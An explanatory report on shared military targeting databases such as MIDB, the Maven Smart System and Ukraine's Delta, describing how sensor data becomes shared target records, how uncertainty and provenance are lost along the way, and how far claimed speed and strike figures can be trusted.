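# Shared military targeting databases: how fused data speeds up command and how its errors spread

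## What a shared targeting database contains and who uses it

A shared targeting database is a store of records about places, units and people of military interest that several command centres can read and update. A command centre is any headquarters or operations cell that plans, approves or directs action. Its staff use the database to find possible targets, learn what stands at a given spot and see what commanders have already approved or forbidden. Armed forces have kept such files for decades. Newer software merges reports from satellites, drones, radars, intercepted signals and analysts, and shows the result to tens of thousands of people, sometimes with a proposed target attached. Headquarters far apart can read the same entry at the same moment, so any error in it can reach all of them.

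Much of the public detail on how such a database works comes from a US manual for the officers and analysts who prepare targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016). Newer editions have replaced it, so its deadlines and field names may have changed.

### One record, field by field

In 2016 the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) was the US armed forces' authoritative database for developing targets. Its records cover facilities, individuals, equipment, organisations and "virtual" entities such as websites and bank accounts. The facility record below is invented, with fields simplified from those in the manual and coordinates that fall in open sea.

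| Field | Invented entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | EX00417, suffix ZZ003 | A unique code for the facility. The first two characters of the suffix stand for the office that created the record. |
| Name | Northfield fuel depot | Other known names go beside it. |
| Coordinates | 12°34′N, 56°07′E | The approximate middle of the site. |
| Function | Fuel storage | A category code for the main purpose of the place. |
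| Status | A | Active. Other letters mark inactive records, records awaiting deletion and new entries awaiting a check. |
| Confidence | "Truth Cannot Be Judged" | The value that appears if the analyst selects nothing. |
| Surroundings | Clinic 300 m to the north-east | Civilian places that a strike might harm. |
| Sources | Two reports, with serial number, author and date | The provenance of the record: who or what produced the data, when, and from which sources. |
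| Dates | Produced 20110302, revalidated 20240611 | When staff first wrote the file and when somebody last confirmed it. |

Under the manual, staff label a site's coordinates "for reference only" because they mark its rough centre and should not be used to aim weapons. Staff derive a new position if the old one is more than a nautical mile from the centre of the facility or falls outside the facility altogether. The function field matters more, since the lawfulness of an attack depends largely on what a place is for. A site with several uses gets either one main code and a written explanation, or a separate record for each use. The manual also distinguishes an installation, such as a whole base, from the facilities inside it, such as a barracks or a depot. Staff assess and approve facilities one at a time.

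Far more people can read a record than can correct it. In the controlled part of MIDB, only the office responsible for a subject can create, change or delete records on it. Anyone else who notices an error sends that office a change request. When staff prepare a strike, they build an electronic target folder around the record. The folder holds material that MIDB cannot, such as drone video.

### The database, the live picture and the software

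The authoritative database, MIDB, is easily confused with the live picture that appears on the same screen. MIDB holds finished intelligence, mostly about things that stay in place, and people update it by hand. The live picture, which US forces call the common operational picture, consists of tracks. A track is a system's running estimate of where one moving object is and what it is, and it changes whenever a new sensor report arrives. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have long set separate rules for the common operational picture and for target records.

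Staff see both through software, which in the United States is increasingly the Maven Smart System (MSS), a platform that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, the version at US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models put yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite or drone pictures. The databases of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own intelligence service, probably feed the same platform, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, an article about the AI model inside MSS. One map can therefore show a detection from the last few minutes beside a judgement that an analyst entered years ago, and refreshing the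 map does not update that judgement.

The shared data is kept in what is usually called the "cloud", meaning computers in data centres that users reach over a network, so a headquarters need not store the data in its own building. Officers who lose one terminal can log in from another, but without a network connection they have only whatever copy is stored locally.

Governments keep secret records out of the public cloud, in separate clouds on separate networks for each level of secrecy. Under the American manual, for example, the person who writes a target file must give one e-mail address on the secret network and another on the top-secret one. Moving a record between levels requires a controlled gateway and someone with the authority to release it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell producers to automate that transfer as far as they can, and to choose the lowest proper classification so that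 allies can read the file. In practice, a "shared" database is several linked stores, and two officers with different clearances may see different versions of the record for the same place.

Secrecy also limits computing power. James Mazol, a senior research official at the Pentagon, said it cannot train an AI model on classified data in commercial data centres (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon has asked Congress for money for government-owned, contractor-run data centres and for computing equipment in containers close to the fighting.

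### From record to strike

If a planner wants to attack the invented fuel depot, its record must first go through target development, the staff work that turns a record into a proposed target. Analysts describe the depot well enough to tell it from its neighbours, explain what it does for the enemy, name the parts it cannot work without, and estimate what the enemy would lose, and for how long, if it were attacked. They also list their sources. A separate reviewer then checks the file, and if it passes, the depot becomes a candidate target.

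Next, intelligence agencies vet the file, and four of them vote on whether its description is accurate: the CIA, the DIA, the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles maps and imagery. Each can agree, agree with comments, disagree or abstain. Others decide whether to attack. Under the 2016 rules, an ordinary vote on a batch of about twenty candidates takes up to ten working days, and an urgent vote takes up to 48 hours. A commander may skip vetting, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that this may significantly increase the risk. Staff need not vet units and equipment that are plainly military by nature.

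Target validation is the check that a proposed target is lawful to attack and serves the operation's objectives. At this stage, operations officers and lawyers take over from intelligence staff. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and the commander or a senior delegate decides. They validate the target once for planning and again for the attack, because the target's surroundings and the rules of engagement can change in between.

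Staff also compare the depot with the no-strike list, which holds protected places such as schools and hospitals. An earlier instruction (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015) has a whole part on how places are nominated for this list, how the list is verified, and how a place's status changes. A hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, for example as an anti-aircraft position. Not every protected place gets a database record, and the 2016 manual gives residential areas as an example. A missing no-strike entry is therefore weak evidence that no civilians are there.

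Specialists then calculate which munition, and how many, would produce the desired effect. Certified analysts measure the exact point of impact in three dimensions, and others estimate the likely harm to people and buildings nearby. Subordinate commands nominate the targets they want struck, a board ranks them, and the commander approves the final list. Operations staff turn it into orders for the units that will attack.

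After the strike, analysts assess the physical damage, whether the depot still functions, how the weapon performed and what else it hit. They add their findings to the folder and recommend whether to strike again.

In a shorter account relayed by Defense One, Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* puts the lawyer after the weapon specialist, probably because he is describing the second round of validation, just before an attack. In any case, this order applies to deliberate planning. In a crisis, forces may attack things that nobody has developed to these standards or vetted. Under the manual, they then consult a standing list of sensitive entities, mainly to protect friendly assets.

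MSS puts several of the steps on one screen. CSIS describes public Pentagon demonstrations in which a user picks an object that the software has detected, compares the available aircraft or weapons by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. That description doesn't mention agency vetting or legal validation, though users may still carry them out. Pentagon policy still requires a human to select every target, according to Defense One.

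### Why forces pooled their data

Older American targeting ran on separate systems. A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff lists separate systems for field artillery, coordinating deep strikes, managing the air battle and distributing intelligence, alongside MIDB and other targeting tools. Many of the sensors behind them had their own data formats. CSIS describes analysts collecting printouts from terminals in different places. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said people moved detections by hand between "eight or nine systems". Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Maven programme, said his people had spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Both men have led the effort they are praising, and Cukor's percentages sound like estimates from memory.

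Satellites and drones collected more imagery than analysts could review. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of the firm's imagery. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan also recorded footage that nobody watched.

The American programme to connect military forces is called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. "Combined" refers to allies, "joint" to the armed services, and "all-domain" to land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. It aims to let a commander see what any service's sensors see and direct whichever unit is best placed to act. The Pentagon has pursued the idea since 2019 and describes it as a set of connected capabilities, so it is not a single machine. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made MSS central to it, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027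 includes $2.3 billion for MSS and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. Progress is hard to judge. CSIS notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still lacked a framework to guide CJADC2 and had yet to set concrete goals and track progress towards them. The auditors also found that the services were duplicating one another's work and that restrictive rules kept data separate.

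### Who runs such systems now

In the United States, Feinberg's memo placed MSS under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, with Palantir as the main contractor. Harper reports that Mazol put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Even in the United States, the public record relies on interested parties. CSIS worked from official demonstrations, press reports, a book of interviews by the journalist Katrina Manson, and unpublished Palantir documents. Many pages of the targeting manual are marked "for official use only," and the Pentagon would not explain why it appeared online, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*.

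NATO bought its own version of MSS in 2025 for its operational headquarters. Its member states approve common procedures, including the *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2016), but they do not agree on every term. A later edition defines a target as any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use lethal or non-lethal means to create particular effects. The United States defines the word more narrowly and reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations. American and allied officers using the same system may therefore disagree about what belongs on a target list.

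Ukraine's Ministry of Defence runs Delta, a domestically developed system that puts reports from drones, other sensors and units on one digital map. Most claims about its performance come from the ministry and the developers, who have reasons to advertise it and to hide its weak points. The United Kingdom is at an earlier stage. Its Strategic Defence Review of 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors and weapons across the services, and the army has been trying out a smaller system called Asgard.

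Israel's armed forces run their own systems and have acknowledged a tool that helps produce targets, called the Gospel in English. Most of what is known about another tool, Lavender, which marks individuals as suspected militants, comes from unnamed intelligence officers who spoke to *+972 Magazine*. The army disputes parts of their account and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

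Outsiders know least about China's systems. The US Defense Department's annual reports to Congress describe a Chinese concept called "multi-domain precision warfare", in which networked sensors and AI would find the weak points in an opponent's forces. These reports give a rival's interpretation of Chinese doctrine, and they do not show whether Chinese command centres have a working shared database on the scale of MSS.

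## How sensor reports become a record that many headquarters can see

At 09:14 a drone films a lorry parked beside a warehouse. Some minutes later a red diamond, the usual military symbol for something hostile, appears on the maps of three command centres: US Central Command, an army corps near the fighting, and an allied headquarters. The lorry and its figures are fictional, but the steps in between follow public accounts of MSS, filled out with common practice in sensor software where the workings of MSS are secret. At most of these steps a program or a person discards part of what the camera recorded. The record usually keeps the position and label but often loses the margin of error, the source and the time of observation.

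### Reading feeds that do not match

MSS took shape in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised finding and striking targets. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University study that draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, Probasco (2024) counted at least 21 software companies involved and heard that there may have been up to 70. Palantir became the main supplier of the screens and the workflow. Other firms wrote algorithms, and the programme sometimes gave several of them the same task to test different approaches. MSS users therefore share a screen and a data store built from many suppliers' software.

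Those parts have to read feeds in many formats. For each feed, engineers write a connector, a program that translates the feed's fields into shared names and units. The drone sends video with a running log of its position, the direction of its camera and the time. A radar sends a distance and a bearing. A written report may give a map grid reference in the middle of a paragraph. The connectors convert all of these into latitude, longitude and a standard time. People in the industry told CSIS that Central Command's count of 179 sources has grown significantly since 2024. MSS can also take in systems that its designers never planned for. Probasco recounts that several services and commands connected their own tools to it during an exercise in October 2021.

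Some records start with a person filling in a form. The Marine Corps has replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application, as Terrill reported in *Military Times*.

A shared format can hold only the kinds of information its designers included. If it has one field for time, the connector can record either when the camera captured the frame or when the message arrived, but not both. The two times are seconds apart for live video, but may be hours or days apart for a satellite image or a written report. A format may also have no field for the margin of error in a position. Suppose the drone is five kilometres from the lorry and its camera points half a degree to one side of the direction recorded in the log. The computed position is then about 44 metres off to the side, which could be enough to put the lorry next to a different building. If the format holds only the coordinates,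 the next user sees a latitude with six decimal places, which looks accurate to about ten centimetres.

### From picture to label

A computer-vision model, a program that has learned from labelled pictures, then searches the video. For each object it finds, it typically produces a box, a label and a score between 0 and 1. It might score this object 0.71 for "missile launcher" and 0.22 for "cargo lorry". The designers have set a threshold, say 0.6, above which the software draws a box on the screen, so the lorry appears as a launcher. If the software keeps only the winning label, this detection looks the same as one with a score of 0.98, and later users can't tell that "cargo lorry" was the runner-up. A score of 0.71 also doesn't mean that the model is right 71 per cent of the time, unless somebody has checked its scores against known cases.

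According to CSIS, analysts remain responsible for reviewing the labels, and MSS makes this quick and straightforward. A review can restore lost information, for example when the analyst notices that the "launcher" has no launch rails. But it can also permanently hide doubt about a label, because a person has now confirmed it, even though the analyst may have had only the same blurred frames to go on.

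The models themselves change. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback, and reports that soldiers who noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy drop. That stops new errors but leaves the algorithm's earlier detections in the store. To find those, staff need each record to identify the model and version that produced the label, not just a source such as "drone video".

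### What an "ontology" is

The detection must now be recorded in the shared data model. Palantir calls its model an ontology, which in software means an agreed list of the kinds of thing a system can describe, with their characteristics and the relations between them. *Core concepts*, a documentation page for Palantir's general-purpose product Foundry, defines the parts of an ontology. MSS also runs on Palantir's platform, so its structure is probably similar.

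| Part | What it is | Example with the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Object type | A kind of entity or event | Vehicle, Facility, Detection |
| Object | One entity or event of that kind | Vehicle V-2291 |
| Property | A characteristic | Class: missile launcher |
| Link type | A relation between two object types | Vehicle "seen at" Facility |
| Action type | A set of changes that a user can make in one go | "Confirm vehicle", "Nominate as target" |

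Palantir compares an object type to a table, an object to a row, and a property to a column. This arrangement is better than 179 separate tables because a search for launchers finds every launcher, whichever sensor reported it. Actions also save time, because one click can change several objects and their links and start further steps, which might include alerting another unit.

The choice of object type determines how much of a model's uncertainty is kept in the record. Under Palantir's definition, an object corresponds to a single real-world entity or event. A "Detection" object records an event, such as a model labelling part of a frame as a missile launcher at 09:14. That record remains true even if the vehicle turns out to be an ordinary lorry. A "Vehicle" object records a thing in the world. If the designers write the model's output straight into a new Vehicle, the database records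 a guess about some pixels as an actual missile launcher with its own identity number. If they keep the Detection as a separate object and link the Vehicle to it, a user can follow the link back to the frame, the score and the time. Palantir's scheme allows both designs, and it is unclear from public accounts of MSS which one it uses.

### New object or old one

Before the software creates a new Vehicle, it has to check whether it already has a record of that vehicle. This step, called association, means deciding whether two reports concern the same object. A simple rule might join reports of the same type of vehicle if they lie within 100 metres and 30 minutes of each other, though real systems use statistical methods. Suppose a radar followed a vehicle to the same street at 08:50. The software can join the lorry to that track or create a new object. It can also link the lorry to the existing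 record of the warehouse.

Wrongly joining two reports merges two vehicles into one, and wrongly keeping them separate shows one vehicle as two. After a join, later readers usually can't see the rejected alternative or any sign that the decision was close. Even a correct join can make old information look current. If an analyst identified the vehicle as a launcher last week and the camera saw only a tarpaulin this morning, the merged object may show "launcher, last seen 09:14", even though the identification is a week old.

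The link to the warehouse needs similar care, because "belongs to" implies something about what the warehouse is for, while "seen at" describes only where the lorry stood. A new detection alone should not change the function that the responsible office has entered in the authoritative database. But an officer who sees a launcher symbol next to a building on the map may still conclude that the two belong together.

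### Who can open the record

The number of possible readers has grown quickly. In May 2024 the army gave Palantir a $480 million contract that let the Pentagon extend MSS across five combatant commands, according to Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform*. These headquarters direct US forces in a region or run a worldwide task such as transport. General Gregory Guillot of Northern Command, which defends North America, said the move would help "eliminate the lines on the map that separate combatant commands". Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports that by September 2026 every combatant command used MSS, and that it had begun to take in logistics, supply and budget data as well. MSS had more than 100,000 users by then, and the Pentagon's James Mazol said the rollout would reach all the commands and the National Guard Bureau, Harper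 reports.

On 1 October 2026 the Marine Corps opened MSS to all its commands, including the reserves. Its earlier licence covered only certain units, and only on SIPRNet, the US military's network for secret information. Terrill writes that about 5,500 Marines had used the system in the month before an August training meeting. Under the new agreement, personnel at any level can get accounts on any network they have permission to use.

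Having an account doesn't give a user access to every record. Probasco found that MSS can restrict data and change the screen layout according to a user's role or clearance. Palantir's general product lets administrators grant roles over the whole ontology or over single resources, and Palantir's *Introductory concepts* describes "Projects", folders of related work that also act as boundaries for permissions. So an officer at the corps might see the lorry's symbol but not be allowed to open the video behind it.

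These limits protect sources, but they also remove the easiest way to judge a report. To someone who can't open the sources, a symbol based on one blurred frame looks the same as one based on a month of intercepted calls. A good design would at least show how many hidden sources there are and the date of the latest one.

### Across secrecy levels and to allies

The report on the lorry may also have to move between networks. Analysts may have pointed the drone at the warehouse because of an intercepted call, and the intercept is top secret while the corps works at secret. Staff can usually release such a report by removing whatever would reveal how they got it. The corps then receives "launcher, 09:14" with no mention of the intercept, and perhaps with a vaguer position. This is a reasonable compromise, but it means the corps receives the conclusion without the evidence behind it.

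Sharing with another country requires a further decision, known as foreign disclosure. CSIS calls the process notoriously slow and describes an MSS feature, Machine-Assisted Disclosure, that automates parts of it. According to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, the feature tracks disclosure policy, processes requests in one portal, and automatically sends releasable products to partner networks. A language model helps users search the policies. An ally may therefore get the report while the lorry is still there, but if someone sets a release rule wrongly, the software repeats the mistake on every product the rule covers.

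NATO members joined a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023, and Probasco says the restrictions by role and clearance helped make that possible. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a September 2026 conference that his department was working with the "Five Eyes" (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and a few other NATO and Asian allies, Defense One reports. NATO has its own version of MSS, so the allied officer may see a copy of the report in another installation. If Central Command later decides that the vehicle was a cargo lorry, the correction has to follow the same route and pass the same checks as the original report. If the ally passes the report back without its source, American analysts could mistake it for a second, independent sighting.

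### Copies near the front, and three diamonds

Palantir promises users a "live, synchronized view of the Battlespace" in documents quoted by CSIS, but that view depends on the network. A headquarters with a poor connection needs a nearby copy of the data, which replication provides by keeping the same data at several sites and passing changes between them. The documents' list of six main MSS capabilities, which is not complete, doesn't include copying data to forward sites. The Pentagon wants containers of computing equipment near the front, which suggests that it expects to need more local copies and processing than it has.

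When a link is slow, engineers usually give small items priority. A symbol and its coordinates take up a few hundred bytes, while a minute of high-definition video takes up many millions. The corps may therefore receive the symbol well before the video that could make somebody doubt it.

By 09:20 all three command centres have the diamond. At Central Command, an analyst with the right clearances can open the object and find the frames, the score and the intercept, if the designers kept them. The corps officer has a label and a time. The allied officer has a label and the time the Americans released it, which may differ from the time the drone saw the lorry. The diamond looks identical in all three centres, and it will look the same at eleven o'clock, when the lorry has gone, unless the software fades old symbols or shows their age beside them.

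### What language models add

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, mostly work on material already in the store. Palantir connects them to MSS through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS describes three tools on this platform: Maven Threads answers questions about documents that users upload, Maven Agent Studio supplies assistants that can draw on an organisation's data and tools, and Maven Logic lets people build small functions without writing code. The underlying model has been Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has told its contractors to remove. Anthropic is contesting that instruction in court.

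An officer with such a tool can ask in plain English which launchers have come near the warehouse since yesterday, instead of setting filters on a map. Sean Batir, a former technology chief of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that the models can also take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. CSIS describes a Palantir example from March 2026 in which another company's AI detected objects, MSS took in the detections, and an assistant then answered questions about them. Text has the greatest volume. Officials put it at about six million pages a day, Terrill reports, though that figure covers the whole system and they don't say how much of it goes through a language model.

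In the Palantir example, a language model worked on the output of a detection model. If the lorry's object contains the word "launcher" but no score, the language model cannot tell how uncertain the detection was, and its answer may make the identification sound firmer. Duplicates can also cause errors, since one lorry with two objects can easily become "two launchers" in a summary. The officer can check an answer that lists the objects it drew on and their times, because prose alone omits the source and date.

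### Delta: records that start with a soldier

Ukraine's Delta began as a digital map, built by volunteers, on which people could mark what they had seen. Sensors and AI came later. *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a *New York Times* report, describes the system in use at an underground command post. Software put coloured frames on live drone video, with green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces, and orange where friend and foe were hard to tell apart. When a red frame marked a Russian soldier, a duty officer typed his coordinates into a computer, and a diamond appeared on the map for every unit in the vicinity. The orange frame is a rare example of software that displays uncertainty, but whether that uncertainty reaches the shared map depends on what the officer enters. Typing can also introduce errors, and a latitude that is off by one in the third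 decimal place moves the marker by about 110 metres.

Drone scouts mark possible targets, operators process radar and sensor data before entering it, and analysts use satellite images. Civilians send tips through chatbots, and staff check these further before they reach the map, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Це те, що ми можемо покласти на стіл світові* (2024). Situational awareness centres in eight cities along the front combine the intelligence, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, which describes Delta in 2024.

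Some units do their own sorting first. In NV's *Данные с поля боя растут экспоненциально*, Vyacheslav Shelestovsky, who commands an intelligence company in the Khartiia corps, said that his company collects data, does a first validation, removes noise, standardises the data, and then matches one set with another. The data includes sound recordings and phones taken from prisoners. He said the company measures itself by how quickly it gets from raw data to a decision. That makes sense at the front, but it doesn't show how often the company discards a faint but true report as noise.

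Early on, entries in Delta were poorly checked, and inaccurate ones piled up until commanders struggled to tell which reported equipment was real, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war*. The developers then brought in about 350 surveillance cameras, satellite intelligence and reconnaissance. By 2024 each object on the map came with a classification, an image and information about its source, CSIS found, and a user who doubted a report could contact the person who had made it. Méheut and Konovalova saw that clicking on one marker, for a Russian howitzer, showed when Ukrainian forces had first sighted it, how often they had attacked it and which units had done so. CSIS adds that Delta never deletes data, so users can study old sightings in an area but have to filter them out to see only current ones.

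The safeguard gets harder to keep as more objects are added to the map. Ukrainian forces entered about 600,000 objects a month in 2024. By mid-2026 the Defence Ministry's count was more than eight million, according to *Over 6,600 enemy targets hit daily in DELTA combat system*, though the two counts may not cover the same things. The same report describes more than 75,000 video streams a day and an AI tool, Avengers, that detects targets in them. If a marker comes from Avengers, there may be no soldier to call, so Delta needs the same records of model, version and score as MSS.

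Front-line reports reach Delta through phones, tablets and laptops, often over Starlink, an American company's satellite internet service. The data is stored on servers in other countries. According to TechRadar, the developers moved it there around the time of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 because Russian attacks threatened data centres in Ukraine. Delta partly reflects Ukraine's wish to keep direct control of its own command software (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), yet it depends heavily on equipment outside the country. Soldiers can keep working through some interruptions. A Ukrainian interviewee in CEPA's *The Heart of War* said that Delta can work offline, whereas Palantir's software is mostly for command centres with strong internet.

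Delta had more than 200,000 registered users by December 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Ministry* (2025). In Radio Svoboda's *Враг на ладони. Как цифровизация и ИИ изменили войну в Украине*, the military analyst Rob Lee says that junior commanders can use Delta, whereas the American army gives access to a narrower group because of the risk of leaks. The Marine Corps' new licence weakens that contrast somewhat. Ukraine also restricts access. In 2024 a soldier could see only the map layers his task required, only for his own area, and only after his commander had confirmed the need, Ukrainska Pravda reported. Watermarks on the map identify the user behind any leaked screenshot.

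Delta exchanges data with allied systems through common standards. CSIS reports that in 2023 it demonstrated compatibility with 15 systems from 10 countries and with Link 16, the NATO data link that F-16 fighters use. Germany is to be the first partner country with access to Delta itself, under a letter of intent described in UA.News' *Ukraine will grant Germany access to the DELTA digital combat system*. Direct access could give allies better data. Link 16 sends compact messages in fixed formats, so a pilot may receive a target's position and identity without the photograph or the name of the soldier who took it. A German officer working in Delta could click on the marker and see both, if the Ukrainians allow it.

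## What shared data has gained in speed and coordination

Supporters of shared targeting data say it saves the time staff spent gathering reports, shortens the path from detection to decision, and lets fewer people handle each target. They also expect it to stop units from striking the same target twice or firing on their own side. Most of the published figures come from interested parties, and nearly all count targets processed or targets struck, which doesn't measure accuracy or military effect. A headquarters may process 100 targets, identify 80 of them correctly, and find that hitting those 80 did little to weaken the enemy.

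### Less time gathering data

Copying data by hand between separate systems slowed planners as well as analysts. For *Defense Command and Control* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) interviewed officials from all 11 combatant commands. The report describes how planners at Central Command collected information separately from operations and logistics staff, then combined it in documents and slides to see whether a plan was feasible. After the Pentagon's AI office joined two large data systems, planners could see supply problems on screen and adjust the plan immediately.

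Commanders also now get new satellite images within minutes instead of hours, with possible targets already marked, Stanley told the September 2026 conference that Defense One covered. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026) that a Delta module called Mission Control replaced two paper forms that drone units had used to report their missions.

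None of these accounts includes a timed comparison, though the gain is plausible because software copies a coordinate faster than a person can retype it. The one percentage they give, Cukor's claim that his people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data, is doubtful. It would leave an analyst on a ten-hour shift only 18 minutes for analysis, and halving the gathering time would raise that to more than five hours. Even mediocre software should then have transformed every intelligence cell that used it, so the figure is probably better read as a complaint than as a measurement.

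### From detection to decision

Three sources claim tenfold gains in targeting. Central Command told GAO that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting tools from the Global Information Dominance Experiments. The Pentagon's AI office runs these experiments about every three months on working networks with live data. An anonymous official quoted in Manson's book said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold increase. CSIS describes the opening day of the Iran war as a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS.

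These could be three separate measurements, or one estimate shared among people who work together. None has a stated baseline. They also mix speed with volume. A cell can handle ten times as many targets a day by working on more of them at once, without handling any one of them faster. GAO attributes the tenfold claim to Central Command and adds no measurement of its own, but it notes that other positive examples are classified, so the public record may understate the gain.

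In October 2025 Ukraine's ministry said that Delta's automatic detection took 2.2 seconds on average and put its accuracy at 70 per cent of "unique units", according to Censor.NET's *Two months of DELTA use at all levels of Armed Forces*. That time presumably runs from when a vehicle appears in the video to when the software marks it, so it covers only the first step towards a decision. The 70 per cent could mean either that the software misses 30 of every 100 vehicles in view, which would leave enemy equipment undetected, or that it is wrong about 30 of every 100 objects it marks, which could send a drone to the wrong place.

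### Scarlet Dragon: 20 people and 2,000

The most quoted evidence on staffing comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco wrote in 2024 that the 18th Airborne Corps had used MSS to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which handled targets that might soon move or disappear. The corps did this with roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell, widely seen as the most efficient in American military history, had more than 2,000 staff to draw on. CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of what MSS has achieved.

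It is hard to say what the corps matched, because Probasco gives no number of targets per hour for either cell, no time from detection to strike, no share of correct decisions and no source for the comparison. Her study is about how the army and its contractors managed to build MSS, and she deliberately leaves out details of its use because it is still in operation. Her team held its interviews between June 2023 and February 2024, quoted nobody by name, and watched one development exercise. The comparison probably came from people who had built or used MSS, who were well placed to know but also had reason to be proud of it.

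The two cells also worked under very different conditions. Scarlet Dragon begins with simple simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets. In 2003 the targets were real, some were hiding, and mistakes could kill people.

The two headcounts may not be comparable. Probasco places 20 people "in" the corps' cell but says the 2003 cell "benefitted from" its 2,000, who may have included many people outside it. An equivalent count for the corps would add the company engineers who sat beside soldiers during exercises, the analysts who supplied intelligence, and the people who trained the detection models and ran the network. If they numbered 180, the corps would have used a tenth of the 2003 staff rather than a hundredth. That would still be a very large saving, so I would reject the precise ratio but not the broader claim.

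Better data probably exists, because General Michael Kurilla, who led the corps and later Central Command, judged the programme by targeting efficiency rather than software milestones, and the army hired a contractor, MORSE Corporation, to test the software continuously. A convincing public test would give two cells of equal size the same mix of real targets and decoys, let only one use MSS, and report each cell's time and errors.

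GAO gives a lower figure for work outside exercises. During a contingency operation, the corps' targeting team processed 55 targets a day. Officials believe advanced AI could raise this to 5,000. Army leaders have also set a goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to leave a target alone. That is one every 3.6 seconds for the cell as a whole, which raises the question of how long anyone can look at each target. The corps also reported a "600 percent improvement in software efficiency" after 62 updates in ten months, but GAO doesn't explain what efficiency means.

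### What the Iran figures count

According to CSIS, MSS helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Terrill reports that defence officials put the total at more than 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. If both counts define a target the same way, the next three days added about 1,000 targets, or roughly 330 a day, a third of the first day's pace.

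The first day's strikes probably relied on a list prepared before the war, since target development and vetting normally take days. The figure of 1,000 would then reflect long preparation and the number of aircraft and missiles within reach, as well as fast software. The pace of strikes on the following days might better indicate how quickly staff could find and approve new targets. But that pace could also have fallen because few worthwhile targets remained or because commanders were saving munitions.

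Neither total shows how much MSS contributed. CSIS does not name an earlier campaign as the baseline for its tenfold increase, and a fair comparison would need similar forces, munitions and planning time. Both totals count places struck, without showing how many were correctly identified or how their loss affected Iran's forces. A misidentified building counts the same as a missile launcher, and the strike on the school in Minab in the same war raises the question of how this pace affected the checking of targets.

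### What Delta's totals count

Ukraine publishes far more numbers than the United States. In August 2025 Defence Minister Denys Shmyhal said that Ukrainian forces used Delta to destroy more than 2,000 targets a day and that he had ordered its introduction at all levels of the armed forces, according to the defence publisher Janes. The ministry's later figures are much higher, including those for September 2026 in RBC-Ukraine's *Рост в девять раз* (2026).

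| Period | Ministry's figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 130,000 in two months | Targets destroyed or damaged, a quarter of them personnel |
| January 2026 | 105,798 | Confirmed drone strikes under a reward programme |
| June 2026 | 200,218 | The same |
| September 2026 | More than 1.8 million | Results of missions entered in Mission Control |

The last row counts missions, not hits. Mission Control records reconnaissance, deliveries and mine-laying as well as strikes. By 1 October 2026 it held records of over 3 million strike missions and nearly 3.6 million reconnaissance missions. The monthly number of entries had risen more than ninefold since the start of the year, and much of that rise probably came from more units using the module.

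The rows for January and June are easier to compare, and confirmed strikes almost doubled in those five months. In both rows, a "target" can still be a soldier, a vehicle, a weapon, a shelter or a small drone. By mid-August, Ukraine had struck more than a million targets with drones since the start of the year, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Ukrainian defenders have neutralized over 260,000 enemy UAVs* (2026). If the million includes the drones in the title, they made up as much as a quarter of it. The ministry's categories don't always match, either. Its June announcement gives a figure of 820,000 reports of engagements over the previous year, but a steady rise from January to June would imply about 918,000 strikes in those six months alone, so a "report" and a "strike" are presumably different things.

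At least two developments besides better data could explain the rise. RBC-Ukraine also reports that Ukraine's procurement agency contracted for 300 per cent more drones in 2026 than in the previous year. An army with several times as many drones should hit more targets whatever software it uses. The reward programme also gives units credit for confirmed strikes, so crews have a reason to film and submit hits they might once have left unrecorded. They may also prefer targets that are easy to confirm.

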